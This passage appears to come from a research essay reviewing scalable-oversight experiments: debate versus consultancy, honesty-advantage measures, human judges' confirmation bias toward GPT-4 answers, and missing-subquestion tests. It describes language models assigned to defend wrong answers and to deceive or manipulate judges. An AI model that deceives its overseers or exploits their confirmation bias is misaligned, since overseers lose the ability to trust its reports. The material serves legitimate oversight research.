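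In 38% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge didn't take it in. In 25%, the judge stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. So even an opponent with access to all the relevant information may fail to raise the decisive point or to convince the judge.

Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to use the evidence more fully, and more skilled consultants to hide it better. Their AI results fit the second prediction. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It was also a poor debater, quoting much less of the story than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. With GPT-4 this weak in both roles, the study detected no difference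 between debate and consultancy.

### Stronger debaters and harder comparisons

In further experiments published in 2024, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, as Zhang and colleagues note in reviewing this work. To create a gap between judge and experts, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, while Kenton and colleagues used debaters that were more capable than the judge or could reason before answering. Kenton and colleagues' setup is closer to the situation of an overseer who can read everything about a software update but doesn't know enough to ask about old records.

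Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that these comparisons are an easy test for debate, a point they credit to Kenton and colleagues. A judge who hears both sides always hears the case for the right answer, but half the time a judge with a randomly assigned consultant hears only the case for the wrong one. We should therefore expect the first judge to do better. The comparison does show that adding an opponent helps when the adviser is wrong half the time, but most advisers people consult are right more often than that.

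In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This can be a hard baseline to beat simply because the consultant often chooses correctly. In a small test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to grade-school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who accepted every answer would be right just as often without providing any oversight.

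They therefore propose measuring how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. Let $p_{\text{true}}$ be the probability the judge gives to an agent's answer when it argues for the true one, and $p_{\text{false}}$ the probability she gives to its answer when it argues for the false one. The agent's advantage from honesty is

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

If a judge believes an honest consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. In a debate where both sides speak at once, a judge who gives the true side 0.8 must give the false side 0.2, so the advantage is about 1.39.

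Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 mathematics problems, giving a calculator to some of the debating models but not to the judge. Honesty had a larger advantage under debate than under the other methods. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, so people might resist such manipulation better. The measure also doesn't detect a missing subquestion, since it rewards truthful answers to whatever question the judge was asked.

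Extra rounds made no significant difference in this experiment, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the same result was common in earlier ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where models practised against copies of themselves, judges were likewise as accurate when each debater had one turn as when each had two, although debaters with a single turn can't answer each other. This is mildly discouraging if we expect rebuttals to expose omissions, but the opening statements may already have contained most of the useful evidence from both sides.

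A comparison in the same study suggests that opponents can help the judge even without replying to each other. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two speakers haven't trained to beat each other. When each speaker has only one turn, this looks exactly like a debate to the judge. Judges were equally accurate with the two formats before the models were trained, but became more accurate with debate later in training. Training against an opponent seems to have changed what the models put in their opening statements. They may have learned to address unfavorable evidence before the other side could mention it, though the experiment measured only whether the judge was right.

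Zhang and colleagues' work from September 2026 includes a test closer to consultancy, in which one language model questioned another about hard scientific and academic problems, with no human participants. Whether the answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest depended on the pair of models. When the researchers told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its defences.

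### When the judge already believes the answer

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no opinion about the story before the debate. An overseer who has just read three good test results, or who trusts the AI system that wrote the update, already has an opinion. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges like this in *Confirmation Bias*.

In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. This looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best.

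They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Her score will be

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 79\%,$$

which beats the model although she hasn't caught a single mistake on a question she couldn't answer herself. The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. On a second test, about stories that participants had no time to read in full, there was no such pattern, as one would expect when people rarely know the answer themselves.

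Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5, and half of them also read an argument for each option. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. People who also read the arguments scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but it didn't enable people to correct the model overall.

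The main experiment involved 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimates again. Half the participants also received six lines of research suggested by GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer.

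Those suggestions are, in effect, a decomposition of the question "is this answer right?" They didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, so people who accepted all its answers without research would have done about as well.

For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, Recchia and colleagues asked an expert which of the six suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. At least one would have helped in every case, but on average only 39% would, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. If two of six suggestions are useful and a reviewer has time for two picked at random, she misses both useful ones 40% of the time. Even a reviewer who picked well might not have found the answer, since many of the suggested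 questions needed substantial research.

More worryingly, the participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer on average after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction should then multiply a person's odds that the answer is right by $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$, even if the answer is wrong. But finding one should cut those odds to an eighth of what they were. Averaged over many wrong answers, the logarithm of her odds should fall. It rose for these participants, so they probably overlooked contrary evidence or gave too much weight to facts that merely fitted the model's answer. Misleading search results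 on a few of the 12 questions could also have contributed.

In a debate about the software update, the judge may start out believing that the update is safe. If the opponent asks about old records and she checks them briefly without finding a problem, she may end up more confident than before. The question is also unwelcome because it means more work and perhaps a delayed release. A persistent opponent could do better than a list of suggestions, since it can show her the damaged record instead of leaving her to look for it. Recchia and colleagues didn't test a debate with rebuttals, and they caution that their results may not extend to one. They recommend that future experiments show judges the AI system's answer first, to reproduce this bias toward an initial belief.

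They also say they know of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the consultant in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. Debate's best results with human judges come from people without prior opinions, so those results may overstate how well debate would work for an overseer who has already seen the answer.

### Missing evidence and missing questions

An experiment that hides a story from the judge tests whether a debater will supply missing evidence about a question the judge already has. Suppose she must decide whether a captain turned his ship around because he feared pirates or because he was low on fuel. One debater quotes the crew talking about pirates, and the other quotes the reading on the fuel gauge. The second quotation in a sense raises a new subquestion about how much fuel was left, but the judge already knew from the two possible answers that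 fuel might matter.

The answers "safe" and "unsafe" contain no such hint about old records. A debater has to think of the records herself, because there is no story that both sides have read in which to find them. There may be no evidence to quote until somebody runs a test, and the judge has no marked quotation to show her that the danger is real. Michael and colleagues also made sure that somebody in their experiment would argue for the right answer. If both candidate updates corrupt old records, the debaters may not want to mention the records at all. The experiments therefore provide some support for the claim that an opponent exposes omissions, but under conditions that make omissions easier to expose.

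Michael and colleagues recognise part of this difference. Their judges had to work out which answer the question's author had in mind. They warn that, with real users, debaters might persuade the judge to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against her interests. A slanted decomposition could also lead her to accept such a framing.

Measuring only the verdict also hides how the judge reached it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight studies don't check whether judges who reject a flawed solution have found its actual flaw. A judge could reject the software update because the opponent had convinced her of an imaginary security hole. She would get credit for the right verdict even though nobody had mentioned old records.

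*FindTheFlaws* provides solutions to hard problems, along with experts' notes on what is wrong with the solutions. Some of its programming examples contain an argument that correctly calls a program faulty but gives the wrong reason. Researchers could use this material in debate experiments to check whether debaters point to real flaws. It is less suited to studying omissions, because in the sets on law, surgery and Lojban, experts label each sentence as correct or flawed, and a consideration the solution never mentions has no sentence to label.

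Human experiments on decomposition itself are rarer. Zhang and colleagues describe one from 2020, in which Saunders and colleagues showed each judge only one step of an argument. Together the judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable. A judge who sees only one step would also struggle to notice that another is missing.

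*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists human experiments that the institute would like researchers to run. One would try to replicate the benefit of cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano reported, since later studies such as Michael and colleagues' left cross-examination out. Another would test prover-estimator debate with people, which would usefully add to the trial with very small language models described earlier. A third would measure whether small changes to an oversight method's inputs greatly change its verdict.

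UK AISI also wants to know whether people who can question a strong model ask the most informative questions. The Battleship players usually didn't.

None of these proposals or the debate experiments above involves removing a known subquestion from a list and counting how often a debater restores it. An experimenter could start with past software releases that failed for a known reason, delete the check that would have caught the failure, and give the judge correct answers to the remaining checks. Some judges would then hear a debate, some would talk to a consultant, and others would see only a prompt to look for gaps. The experimenter would record separately whether anyone named the missing check, whether the judge accepted that it mattered, and whether she changed her verdict. The experimenter would also use releases with complete lists to measure how often debaters persuade a judge that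 something is missing when nothing important is.
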